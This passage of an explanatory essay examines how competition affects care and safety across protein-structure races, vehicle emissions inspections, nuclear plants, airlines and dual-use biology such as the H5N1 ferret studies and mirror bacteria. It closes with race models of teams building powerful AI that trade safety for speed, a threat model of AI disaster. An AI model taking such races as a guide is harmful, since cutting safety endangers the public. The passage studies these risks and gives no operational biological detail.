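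Neither explanation depends on a competitor, so Challenger is evidence about deadlines rather than rivals. Europe's Ariane rocket was taking satellite business from the shuttle, but no rival would have overtaken NASA if it had waited for a warmer day to launch.

### Rushed proteins

The best data on real races between scientists come from structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. In *Race to the Bottom*, Hill and Stein (2025) used the Protein Data Bank, a public archive where researchers deposit the structures they work out. These records come from people doing their ordinary jobs, unlike data from laboratory experiments on races. The main sample contains 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind.

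Hill and Stein needed to know how important each protein had looked before anyone solved its structure. They used facts that researchers would have known beforehand, such as the type of protein, the organism it came from and the number of earlier papers about it, to predict how highly the structure would rank for citations over three years. The prediction is rough, explaining only about 18% of the variation in actual rankings.

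They counted a race whenever a second team deposited its own structure of a protein before the archive released the first team's. They measured the time from collecting the X-ray data to depositing the structure, which leaves out the often slow work of growing crystals. To measure quality, they combined three scores: the sharpness of the data, the model's fit to data held back for checking, and the share of implausible angles in the protein's backbone.

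Hill and Stein then compared proteins at the 90th percentile of importance with proteins at the 10th. The more important proteins were 3.8 percentage points more likely to involve a race, from a base of about 6%. Researchers finished their structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that otherwise took 1.8 years, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. A drop of that size would move an average structure to roughly the bottom quarter.

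Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality because those proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for protein size, the best available sign of difficulty, shrank the gap by only about a tenth. For a stronger test, Hill and Stein compared other researchers with structural genomics centres, publicly funded groups that try to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. The centres publish papers on only about 20% of their structures, compared with more than 80% for other researchers, so they have less to fear from a rival who publishes first. If difficulty were the whole explanation, quality should fall just as steeply with importance at the centres as elsewhere.

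It did fall at the centres, but only by about 0.3 standard deviations. Hill and Stein attribute the remaining 0.4 to competition. The centres also spent slightly longer on important proteins, while other researchers spent less time on them, and the two patterns differ by more than four months. The comparison assumes that hidden difficulty rises with importance equally in both groups, which is hard to check because the centres mostly chose simpler and less studied proteins. But the centres may also race a little themselves, in which case 0.4 is too low.

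Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in which they asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project and told some of them, chosen at random, that another team was almost certainly working on it too. Those who expected a rival said they would finish in 11 months, compared with 17 for those who expected none, but their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments, was only 3.4% lower. Researchers in most other fields answered similarly. People may not like to admit that they would skip checks, so the true effect could be larger.

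Later teams eventually recover most of the lost quality by solving the same proteins again. But they start almost from scratch, at about $120,000 each time, and Hill and Stein estimate the total cost since 1971 at between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion. The prize doesn't have to be enormous to make people hurry. In an earlier study of the same archive, *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (2023), Hill and Stein found that teams who lost a race were only 2.6% less likely to publish, although winners got more attention.

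These findings all concern the quality of results. A low-quality protein structure can delay the design of a drug, but it does not injure the person who produced it or anyone nearby. A laboratory that skimps on refining its data may also take fewer safety precautions, but Hill and Stein did not measure that.

### Emissions tests in New York and Chile

Vehicle inspection is more closely related to safety, because dirty exhaust harms people's lungs. New York State fixes the price that private garages charge for tests, so they can attract drivers by letting cars pass but not by charging less. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, found that drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return to the same garage the next year, and a garage earns far more from repairs than from tests.

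Bennett and colleagues analysed 28 million tests from 2007 to 2010 at more than 11,000 garages. After they allowed for the car's model, age, mileage and location, each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points. Since 7% of cars failed, that is roughly one extra pass for every 80 cars that should have failed. The effect is small, although the first competitor made about three times as much difference as the average one.

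Two findings suggest that the higher pass rates came from cheating rather than better repairs. First, pass rates did not rise with the number of nearby competitors at organisations that test only their own fleets and so have no customers to lose. Second, each additional competitor raised the pass rate of cars built before 2001 by about 0.25 percentage points but hardly changed that of newer cars, which were harder to cheat for. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the car's computer, but this also resets indicators that show whether the car has since been driven far enough for a fair test. The older cars could pass with two of these indicators unset, and the newer cars with only one unset.

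Competition had a much larger effect in Chile, where the government decides how many firms may test cars in each area. Barahona, Montero and Skorin (2026), in *Competition and Misconduct in Certification Markets*, studied more than 15 million inspections of cars at least ten years old. When a new competitor arrived, a car's chance of passing both its emissions and safety checks at an existing firm rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The emissions pass rate alone rose by about 5 points from 90%, so firms failed about half as many polluting cars as before. The change was greatest where a monopoly got its first rival, and it began at least six months before the rival opened, as if firms were building a reputation for easy passes.

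Barahona and colleagues think this explains the small effect in New York, where most garages already had plenty of rivals and one more made little difference. They applied Bennett and colleagues' method to Santiago, which also has many firms, and found virtually no effect. If they are right, comparing crowded markets with slightly more crowded ones will miss most of the harm competition does.

Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes a study in which carmakers cheated more on emissions when they faced stronger competition, measured partly by how many similar models buyers could choose from.

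### Nuclear plants after deregulation

American nuclear power seems to contradict these results. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities owned the country's reactors and could charge customers enough to cover their costs. When states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the reactors to independent companies, which had to sell their power at the market price. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety.

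Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, compared the reactors that utilities sold with those they kept, before and after the sales, which removes any trend that affected the whole industry. The sold reactors had fewer unplanned power changes, fewer fires and fewer serious enforcement actions, and their workers received less radiation. They also generated considerably more electricity, which by itself might have led to more incidents.

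Hausman suggests that the cost of a shutdown explains this. A reactor is expensive to build but cheap to run, so its owner makes a large profit every hour it runs and loses that profit whenever an incident stops it. A regulated utility had less to lose, because its customers covered its costs anyway.

The improvement itself is less certain. In *Market deregulation and nuclear safety* (2019), Lei and Tsai corrected what they saw as problems in the data and methods. The effect on unplanned shutdowns became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant when they excluded 2008 and 2009. Hausman published a reply the same year. The safest reading is that selling the reactors did not make ordinary incidents more common and may have made them rarer. Meltdowns are too rare for these data to show whether they became more or less likely.

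The sold reactors were not really in a race, either. The plants sold electricity into the same market, so an owner who postponed a repair would not have beaten another owner to anything.

### Airlines

Airlines compete directly for customers, and Congress increased that competition in 1978 by letting them set their own fares and choose their routes. Many people feared that airlines would skimp on maintenance, which passengers cannot see. Accident rates kept falling, which is reassuring, but aircraft and training were also improving, and the rates might have fallen faster without the added competition.

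Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, followed 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that the less profitable ones had more accidents and other incidents, particularly if they were among the smaller of the 35. Stamolampros, in *Economic pressures on airlines’ safety performance*, reports that airline safety varies with fuel prices and other economic conditions, and that managers' decisions are a more likely reason than the effect on staff.

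Peter Madsen of Brigham Young University found a different pattern among 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007. According to BYU, the airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than their target. An accident was 7% less likely for every 10% by which results differed from the target. An airline that has almost reached its target may be tempted to save a little on safety to get there, while one that is far ahead, or too far behind to reach it, has less reason to. Like Vaughan, Madsen doubts that managers make this choice consciously.

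Airlines in serious financial trouble look dangerous in Rose's data and relatively safe in Madsen's. The two studied different periods and measured success differently, so they may both be right. But neither measured competition itself, and expensive fuel can reduce an airline's profits just as rivals can.

### When competition lowers care

The settings differ in what customers can see, who bears the harm and who else is checking.

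| Setting | Care under competition | What customers can see | Who bears most of the harm | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Fell | Public quality scores | Later researchers | Journal reviewers |
| Emissions tests | Fell | Whether the car passed | People who breathe the air | Audits of garages |
| Nuclear plants | No clear fall | Very little | The owner for a shutdown, the public for a meltdown | A regulator that can close the plant |
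| Airlines | No clear fall overall; worse at some airlines under financial pressure | Very little, except crashes | Passengers, and partly the airline | A safety regulator |

Letting customers see quality does not help if they want the wrong thing. Drivers in New York knew how lenient garages were and rewarded them for it. The economist Ian Savage observes that airlines rarely compete openly on safety. Part of the reason may be that passengers, who do want safety, cannot judge it.

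It seems to matter more whether the person who chooses also suffers the harm. Chile's vehicle inspections covered both exhaust and brakes, and inspection firms became more lenient about both when a competitor arrived. Fine-particle pollution nearby rose by about 20%, but Barahona and colleagues found no increase in road accidents. They suggest that a driver who learns of faulty brakes will repair them or drive carefully even if the car passed, whereas few people will pay to clean up exhaust that mostly harms strangers. This explanation fits the results, but mechanical faults cause only some accidents, so the study could have missed a small increase.

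A regulator's presence alone does not ensure care. New York audited every garage in 2010, revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, yet the leniency that Bennett and colleagues found continued. An inspector who visits once a year will miss most wiped computers. Nuclear inspectors watch far fewer sites and can stop a plant from earning anything, which is why Hausman thinks her result depends on strict regulation.

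Firms also take more care when they expect to stay in business. New garages in New York, 40% of which closed within a year, responded to competition about four times as strongly as established ones. Rose's small, unprofitable airlines may have been in a similar position. Hausman warns that an owner might likewise skip repairs on a reactor it is about to close.

Even a firm with a secure future has too little reason to prevent the worst accidents, because it cannot lose more than it owns. Suppose a reactor's owner would lose $2 billion in a meltdown that does $100 billion of damage, and a precaution costing $1 million a year would cut the yearly chance of a meltdown from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000. The precaution is worth $5 million a year to society but only $100,000 to the owner, who will not buy it unless a regulator requires it. The same owner would spend $1 million to remove a one-in-ten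 chance of a $30 million shutdown. A plant can therefore have fewer and fewer ordinary incidents while its owner still spends too little on preventing a meltdown.

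## Engineered viruses and mirror bacteria, 2001 to 2026

A laboratory that studies pandemic viruses is in much the same position as the owner of a reactor. It can lose its funding and reputation, but if a virus escaped, the damage to other people could far exceed what the laboratory is worth.

The organisers of the 1975 Asilomar conference had kept weapons off their agenda, but from 2001 biologists could no longer set misuse aside. That year Australian scientists looking for a way to control mice reported that they had accidentally made mousepox, a relative of smallpox, much deadlier. In the autumn, letters containing anthrax killed five Americans, and the US government later concluded that a microbiologist at one of its own army laboratories had sent them.

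### Do life scientists see danger in their own work?

In 2007 the US National Research Council and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) emailed a questionnaire to 10,000 life scientists who belonged to the AAAS. The National Academies' *Results of the Survey*, published in 2009, reports that 1,570 of them, or 15.7%, completed it. Of those who were then doing research, 16% considered their work dual-use, meaning that someone could misuse the results.

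The questionnaire also listed seven kinds of experiment that a government advisory board thought might need special review, such as making a microbe more harmful or bringing back an extinct one. Eighty-two respondents said their current work included at least one of these, but 30% of them, only about 25 people, did not regard it as dual-use. Some may have had good reasons, because the list is meant for initial screening and not everything on it is dangerous.

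More respondents had acted on their concerns than the organisers expected. Fifteen per cent said they had changed how they worked because they feared that someone might use their research for bioterrorism. Most of these had become more guarded in conversation. About 4% of all respondents had decided against a particular project, and 2% had altered a manuscript. Among scientists who considered their own work dual-use, 38% had changed something, compared with 11% of those who did not. At a biosecurity meeting in Budapest in 2008, 43 of the 59 people who took part in a show of hands guessed that fewer than ten American life scientists had made any such change, whereas 260 survey respondents said they had.

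People who worry about misuse were probably more likely to answer, though. A quarter of respondents said they had at some time worked with "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that the US government regulates, while fewer than 10% of American life scientists could legally work with them in 2007. Part of the gap comes from work done before registration became compulsory. The National Academies' *Approach*, which describes the method, explains that nobody could compare those who replied with those who did not, because the AAAS had separated names from answers to protect confidentiality. The committee therefore refused to generalise from the results even to other AAAS members.

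Interviews can show why a scientist who knows about a danger does not apply it to her own bench. Engel-Glatter and Ienca, in *Life scientists’ views and perspectives on the regulation of dual-use research*, spoke to 19 microbiologists, virologists and cell biologists in Switzerland between October 2012 and February 2013, just after a public row over bird flu. All 19 knew about the debate, but almost none had considered the security side of their own work. They explained that their microbe was not very harmful, that it did not infect people, or that they were only studying how it behaved and not trying to change it. These may well have been sound judgements, but most of the 19 had not made them until an interviewer asked. (Engel-Glatter and Ienca also cite the American survey as showing that most researchers who did experiments of concern failed to see their work as dual-use. In fact 70% did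 see it.)

Scientists' awareness of misuse seems to depend on what they work with. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research*, an account of another Swiss project, found that scientists who worked with harmful infectious agents discussed misuse regularly, while participants from other fields thought their colleagues, and even their biosafety officers, seldom considered it. For *The Dual-Use Education Gap*, Vinke, Rais and Millett (2022) surveyed 192 people from 74 universities in 29 countries to learn what life science students knew about dual-use research that doesn't involve pathogens. They concluded that universities had failed to teach the subject.

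Researchers with experience of dangerous materials can also overlook how their own work could be misused. *When All Research Is Dual Use*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes researchers at an American drug company who had worked with neurotoxins and Ebola, and who spent years building AI models to predict whether a compound would be toxic. They did not consider that their models might help someone design a poison until a security conference asked them to speak about misuse.

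In a survey about ordinary laboratory accidents, reported in Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, 86% of about 2,400 scientists from all fields said their laboratories were safe places to work, although just under half had been injured in one. Most of the injuries were cuts and needle pricks, which can happen in a reasonably safe laboratory. But only 60% of respondents had received training on the particular hazards they worked with, and more than a quarter of junior researchers had hidden an injury from their supervisor or not reported it. Around 40% of juniors said that people worked alone in their laboratory every day, compared with 26% of senior scientists, so some supervisors may not know how often this happens. The respondents had registered on a journal's website or been forwarded the survey by colleagues who had, so the percentages are only a rough guide.

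Greene, Relman and Palmer (2025), in *Unmet Expectations*, asked researchers at one leading American university how often a typical scientist in their field should think about a particular risk, and how often they thought about it themselves. The risk was either laboratory accidents, deliberate misuse of materials, or the release of dangerous information. Of the 84 people whose answers could be compared, only 17 thought about the risk as often as they said a typical scientist should. For deliberate misuse, the figure was 2 out of 31.

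Most of these researchers worked with fairly harmless organisms, so rarely thinking about misuse may have done no damage. It is also easy to say in a survey that other people should be more careful. But Greene and colleagues asked about career pressures too, and only seven participants believed that these pressures encouraged scientists to consider risks. Most thought they discouraged it. This is some of the most direct testimony from life scientists that competition for jobs and publications makes them think less about danger, although it reflects their opinion of their profession and does not measure what anyone neglected.

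### Bird flu in ferrets

The H5N1 bird flu virus does not spread readily between people, but by 2011 it had killed nearly 60% of those with confirmed infections. In September of that year Ron Fouchier, a virologist at the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, told a conference in Malta that his group had produced an H5N1 virus that passed through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers most often use as stand-ins for people. He called it "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make".

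He had competitors. *Dangerous for ferrets* (Doherty and Thomas, 2012) reports that Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin turned out to have similar findings, and that other researchers had apparently tried and failed. The two successful teams were rivals, but *Engaging the normative question in the H5N1 avian influenza mutation experiments* describes them as subcontractors on a single NIH award.

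Fouchier clearly recognised the hazard. His staff were vaccinated against the virus, worked through gloves fitted to sealed cabinets, and handled animals in pairs. Critics objected to the experiments even when everything went to plan. They did not accuse either team of dropping a safeguard to get ahead.

The first dispute was about publication. Fouchier had sent his paper to *Science* and Kawaoka his to *Nature*. As *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* recounts, the US National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity recommended against publishing them. The board changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and the papers appeared in full in May and June. Meanwhile, the Dutch government used a law meant for weapons materials to make Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could send his manuscript abroad.

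In January 2012, 39 flu researchers, including Fouchier and Kawaoka, announced that they would stop such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Casadevall and Shenk (2012), in *The H5N1 Moratorium Controversy and Debate*, called it "a historic moment for science". As with Paul Berg's moratorium on recombinant DNA, the field's leaders supported it, which helps to explain why it held. But Berg had asked for a halt before the most worrying experiments were done, whereas Fouchier and Kawaoka had already finished theirs and submitted the results. They gave up less by stopping than they would have a year earlier, and the pause also held back anyone trying to catch up with them.

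In October 2014 the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could reasonably be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better able to spread between them through the air. It asked researchers already funded for such work to pause it voluntarily, and identified 18 NIH projects that might be affected. Ordinary surveillance and vaccine work continued.

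### Two million deaths, or once in 33 billion years

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Thomas Inglesby, who ran a centre for health security, supported the halt and tried to quantify the risk. Their calculation, in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), has three parts.

The first is the chance that someone in the laboratory catches the virus. Reports to the US government from 2004 to 2010 recorded four infections at biosafety level 3, the second-highest level of containment, in 2,044 laboratory-years of work with select agents. That is about 0.2% per laboratory per year.

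The second is the chance that the infection spreads out of control, estimated at 5% to 60% in simple models. Multiplying these probabilities gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic per laboratory-year.

The third is the number of deaths. Past flu pandemics infected 24% to 38% of the world's population, which was then about 7 billion. If an engineered virus killed between 1% and 60% of the people it infected, these inputs give about 17 million to 1.6 billion deaths. (The article as first printed gave 2 million to 1.4 billion, which does not match its own inputs at the lower end.)

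The expected number of deaths, which is the chance of a pandemic multiplied by the deaths it would cause, was between 2,000 and 1.4 million for each year that one laboratory did the work. An estimate based on infection records from NIH laboratories, counted by hours worked, was higher, at 10,000 to more than 10 million for each full-time worker. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the estimates illustrative and listed reasons why they might be too high, including the better containment in many flu laboratories and the possibility that a virus that spreads between ferrets would not spread between people.

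Fouchier (2015), in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, replied with a calculation for his own laboratory, which ten people could access. He accepted the 5% to 60% range as a starting point, but multiplied both it and the infection rate by a series of reduction factors.

| Input | Fouchier's change | Lowers the risk by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| Infection rate | From 1 in 511 to less than 1 in 7,000 laboratory-years | 14 |
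| Sealed cabinets, training, working in pairs | Assumes one-tenth as many infections | 10 |
| Vaccination | Prevents 65% of infections | 3 |
| Antiviral drugs after an exposure | Prevent 80% of the rest | 5 |
| Treated, vaccinated workers give off less virus | One-hundredth as much | 100 |
| Quarantine | One contact or none, not about 100 | 100 |
| Virus adapted to ferrets, not people | Spreads half as well | 2 |
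| All together | | About 40 million |

His first change combines two adjustments. He replaced four cases with fewer than one, because none of the reported infections involved a virus. He also counted per worker, and his laboratory had ten workers, while the average American laboratory had 34 people with access.

Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures imply that a single laboratory would cause one pandemic in about 850 to 10,000 years. Fouchier's imply that an infection would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years, which he called negligible because the Earth is about 5 billion years old. The estimates differ by a factor of up to about 40 million. Better containment and a lower infection rate explain only a small part of this gap. The two factors of 100, for reduced shedding and for quarantine, together account for a factor of 10,000.

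Those two factors are also the easiest to dispute. *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2015) estimates that drugs and vaccination make a person less infectious by a factor of 5 to 8, and only if someone notices the infection in time. Quarantine also works only for known infections. If a tenth of infections went unnoticed, even a perfect quarantine could not reduce the risk by more than a factor of ten. Fouchier multiplies the factors as though the precautions fail independently, but a single unnoticed exposure would defeat both the drugs and the quarantine.

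Fouchier's cabinets could not protect people outside his well-prepared laboratory, and an infection might happen there instead. In three accidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2014, staff sent out material they believed was harmless. One sample contained live anthrax, another may have contained live Ebola virus, and the third was a mild flu virus contaminated with a deadly one.

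Lipsitch and Inglesby also defended their infection rate. Seeing no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to 3 in 2,044, nearly the rate they had started with. Workers at containment laboratories in several other countries had caught viruses. The recorded infections had also occurred among staff who often already had vaccines and drugs, so subtracting the benefit of these again would count it twice.

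Fouchier's estimate falls from 33 billion years to about 27 million if only the two large factors change, so that vaccines and drugs make an infected worker eight times less infectious and quarantine comes too late to help. It falls to about 14,000 years if Lipsitch and Inglesby are also right about the infection rate and his cabinets do not lower it further. A pandemic that killed 17 million people once every 14,000 years would mean about 1,200 expected deaths a year from one laboratory.

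Fouchier gave no death toll of his own. He pointed out that doctors miss mild cases of bird flu, so the true death rate is probably well below 60%, and that no ferrets had died after catching his virus through the air. Only six ferrets had caught it that way, so the result is compatible with a death rate of up to 46%. Neither side had much evidence about how lethal such a virus would be, and the upper end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range depends on an engineered virus remaining just as lethal after gaining the ability to spread.

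Fouchier's claim that the virus was poorly suited to people weakened the case for the research, whose main practical purpose was to identify mutations that would warn of a natural pandemic. If viruses adapted to ferrets are mostly harmless to people, those mutations make poor warning signs. Lipsitch and Inglesby also thought it odd that Fouchier had described the virus as dangerous in 2011 but as mild by the time he needed permission to continue. Fouchier argued in his defence that scientists routinely grow viruses in animals to make them less harmful to people, and that natural pandemics, which arrive about every 30 years, are a far greater threat than laboratories.

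Both sides had commitments. Fouchier disclosed that the EU and NIH funded his research and that he held a related patent, and Lipsitch had already argued in print for safer alternatives. But Fouchier's figure of 33 billion years is hard to believe as an estimate of the real risk, for the same reason as the NASA managers' 1 in 100,000. The chance that he had left something out of his model was much greater than the chance he calculated with it.

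For the official review, the consultancy Gryphon Scientific estimated the risk of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* gives the estimate as 0.002% to 0.1% a year, or one pandemic every 1,000 to 50,000 years. The paper doubles this to allow for deliberate misuse, then quadruples it on the assumption that three-quarters of the research happens in other countries, which gives a worldwide risk of 0.016% to 0.8% a year.

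### The unilateralist's curse

A dangerous experiment can go ahead even if almost everyone who could do it decides against it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten groups could each do an experiment that would cause more harm than good. Each group studies the question honestly and independently, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it should go ahead. The chance that all ten hold back is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, so there is about a 65% chance that at least one goes ahead.

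| Groups able to do the experiment | Chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 2 | 19% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |

The curse operates even if none of the ten groups wants a prize or fears a rival, because the most optimistic group makes the decision. A race makes it worse by giving every group a reason to lean towards optimism.

Reviewers can differ widely in how they rate the same project. Greene, Alexanian and Palmer (2025), in *Mapping variation in dual use risk assessments of synthetic biology projects*, asked 18 people with experience of such reviews to assess real student projects, including one on a fungus that kills cockroaches. On some projects, the experts' ratings covered four of the five levels of risk. Their estimates of how much synthetic biology research could be dual-use ranged from 3% to 100%. The experts rated alone, and committees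 would probably differ less, but a team at a strict institution could still see a rival elsewhere get approval for the same work.

Groups can escape the curse by deciding together. If the ten groups voted and a majority had to agree, the chance of wrongly going ahead would fall to about 1 in 7,000. This assumes that their mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for scientists who read the same papers and want the same grants. Requiring everyone's consent would be safer still, but it could block experiments worth doing. If each group had a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to such an experiment, there would be a 65% chance that at least one of them blocked it.

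The two leading bird flu groups shared a funder, which could decide for both at once, but only because they needed its money. Engel-Glatter and Ienca note that new studies of this type kept appearing while the American halt was in force. One of their interviewees doubted that national bans could work, because "one cannot prevent such research in other countries".

### American policy since the halt

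The funding halt ended in December 2017, when the US health department began to review such proposals one at a time before paying for them. Few projects went through this review. After the Covid-19 pandemic began, an argument about whether it had started in a Chinese laboratory made the subject political.

In May 2024 the government published a broader policy that covered both dual-use research and pathogens with enhanced pandemic potential. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. Many of the people who would have to apply it found its language vague and its scope uncertain.

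President Trump signed an executive order to replace the policy on 5 May 2025, a day before it was due to start. The order ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight, and suspended it in the United States until a new policy was ready. (Gain of function means giving an organism a new or stronger ability.) The order's definition of dangerous research used nearly the same seven outcomes as the 2007 questionnaire. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal research money for up to five years. The order also asked for a plan to cover research that the government does not fund, which earlier policies had mostly not covered.

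NIH told universities to search their own projects for work that the order might cover, and that summer it suspended dozens of studies. The White House science office had 120 days to write the new policy but missed the September 2025 deadline, so researchers had to decide for themselves which experiments were dangerous enough to stop. The surveys suggest that scientists disagree about this and that many have never considered the question in their own work.

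The order applies to American grant-holders alike, so none of them falls behind another by obeying it. It also restrains foreign laboratories that depend on American money, but it does not bind the rest of the world, so the restraint is otherwise unilateral.

### Mirror bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other, like a left and a right hand, but life uses only one of each pair. Proteins are made of left-handed amino acids, and DNA is built with right-handed sugars. Chemists can make the mirror forms, which interest drug companies because the body's enzymes are shaped to fit natural molecules and break down mirror ones slowly. A mirror bacterium would be a whole cell built from mirror molecules. Nobody has come close to making one.

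Some biologists hoped to make a mirror cell. Kate Adamala, who builds artificial cells at the University of Minnesota, was working towards one but gave the project up after looking closely at the risks. In December 2024 she and 37 other scientists published a warning in *Science*, along with a technical report of about 300 pages. The group included Craig Venter, whose institute had made the first bacterium with a synthetic genome, and the Nobel Prize winners Jack Szostak and Gregory Winter. Inglesby also signed the warning, as did David Relman, one of the three people behind the university survey.

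Their argument begins with the immune system, which detects bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules and has to cut up their proteins before it can mount a full response. Mirror proteins resist cutting, and animals make few antibodies against them. A mirror bacterium that got into a person, another animal or a plant might therefore multiply with little opposition.

The same mismatch would protect mirror bacteria outdoors. Viruses that kill bacteria must recognise their surfaces and use their machinery, so natural viruses could not infect mirror bacteria, and many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest them. Mirror bacteria could then spread through soil and water like an invasive species, but with few natural enemies and no practical way to remove them. The signatories thought such an organism was at least a decade away. Unless strong evidence emerged that it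 would be safe, they wanted nobody to make one, even with built-in safeguards, and they asked funders not to pay for attempts. They did not want to stop work on mirror molecules.

One objection is that a mirror bacterium would starve, because most of the food in nature has the wrong handedness for it. The signatories replied that some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no handedness, that ordinary bacteria can live on these, and that an engineer could add the ability to use others. They accepted that it might grow slowly, but slow growth would matter less to an organism that nothing was attacking. Nobody knows how these effects would balance in a real body or field, and the signatories want to prevent the only experiment that could settle the question. Percy Bridgman was in a similar position when he worried that a bomb might ignite the sea. Unlike Bridgman, the people who raised doubts about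 mirror bacteria were experts in the field, and they did so many years before anyone could do the experiment.

Other scientists objected that the danger was too remote to justify restrictions that might spread to useful chemistry. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in Hangzhou, whose laboratory makes mirror versions of the enzymes that copy DNA, argued in *Nature* in 2025 against halting research on mirror molecules. A detailed public warning could also give somebody the idea. The signatories judged that scientists would have thought of it anyway, and that an early discussion was safer than a late one.

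Scientists discussed mirror bacteria in February 2025 at a meeting marking fifty years since Asilomar, and held conferences on them at the Institut Pasteur in Paris in June and at the University of Manchester in September. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary worldwide moratorium on making mirror cells. Much of the discussion at Manchester was about how early to stop research that could lead to a mirror cell. The hardest case was a mirror ribosome. Ribosomes assemble a cell's proteins, and a mirror one could make long mirror proteins, which are slow and expensive to make chemically. It would also remove one of the biggest obstacles to building a mirror cell.

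Scientists probably found it easier to reject mirror bacteria because no reward was close. No company had promised investors a mirror bacterium, no laboratory expected to finish one within a few years, and mirror molecules could provide most of the foreseeable benefits without a living cell. Adamala gave up a long-term project but could continue to build ordinary artificial cells. The unilateralist's curse was also weak, because no group was able to make a mirror bacterium.

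Another explanation is that the danger was worse. A bird flu pandemic would end, while mirror bacteria might stay in the environment permanently, so scientists might have refused to make them even if the prize had been large. We can't separate the two explanations with one case, but the way opinion divided suggests that the prize may have mattered. Scientists agreed fairly easily about a mirror cell, which was distant and had little commercial use, but argued about a mirror ribosome, which is closer and could be worth a great deal to whoever builds it first.

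## Models and experiments on technology races, 2013 to 2026

In a mathematical model, a researcher can change the prize and keep the danger the same, whereas nobody can rerun the debate over mirror bacteria with a larger prize to see whether biologists would still be cautious. Most models of technology races since 2013 have been about AI. They start from the same conflict as the two-developer example, in which haste helps a developer win but adds to a danger that everyone shares.

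### A race between unequal teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability c is a random number between 0 and µ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety), and the team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Only the winner's AI matters. It works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

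Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between the teams. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by ∆. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − ∆. It would then win with an AI that works with probability s − ∆, so overtaking is worth s − ∆ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), because the leader succeeds with probability s and the runner-up values that success at 1 − e. The runner-up therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

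s − ∆ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ ∆ ÷ e.

The leader can sustain a safety level of at most ∆ ÷ e, where ∆ is its lead. If the lead is at least as large as e, the leader can be completely safe. With e at 1 and a lead of 0.3, its safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If e falls to 0.5, the same lead allows a safety of 0.6, and the chance of disaster drops to 40%. The runner-up never wins, but the leader gives up more safety the closer the runner-up is.

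Two random numbers between 0 and µ differ by µ/3 on average. When µ and e are both 1, the leader's safety therefore averages one third, and the overall chance of disaster is 67%.

### Why information can make a race more dangerous

The chance of disaster would be lower if neither team knew anybody's capability, including its own. A team that cuts its safety s by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x ÷ µ, and winning instead of the rival is worth s × e. But the cut also makes its AI more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, which lowers its expected payoff by x ÷ 2. The gain and the loss are equal when s = µ ÷ 2e. With µ and e at 1, both teams choose a safety of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50% instead of 67%.

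Armstrong and colleagues also worked out a case in which each team knows only its own capability. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with e at 1:

| µ | Teams know no capabilities | Each knows only its own | Each knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 83% | 83% |
| 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |

A higher µ makes the race safer because ability then matters more than cutting corners. But some races will still be close by chance, and when two teams know they are nearly level, they can see that a small cut in safety would change the winner. Each then has a reason to cut safety further than the other, until little is left. Teams that do not know how they compare cannot react to a close race in this way.

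It is less certain whether private or public knowledge is safer. Armstrong and colleagues found that public knowledge can be safer when both µ and e are low. In a later model, Emery-Xu found public information safer except when the race is highly decisive (*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*). Teams that can see each other's capabilities may learn that they are far apart, and then compete less.

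The value of e matters at least as much as what teams know. When µ is 1 and teams have full knowledge, lowering e from 1 to 0.1 reduces the chance of disaster from 67% to about 10%. The high figures therefore apply to developers who regard losing as about as bad as a disaster, not to those who merely want to win.

### Adding competitors

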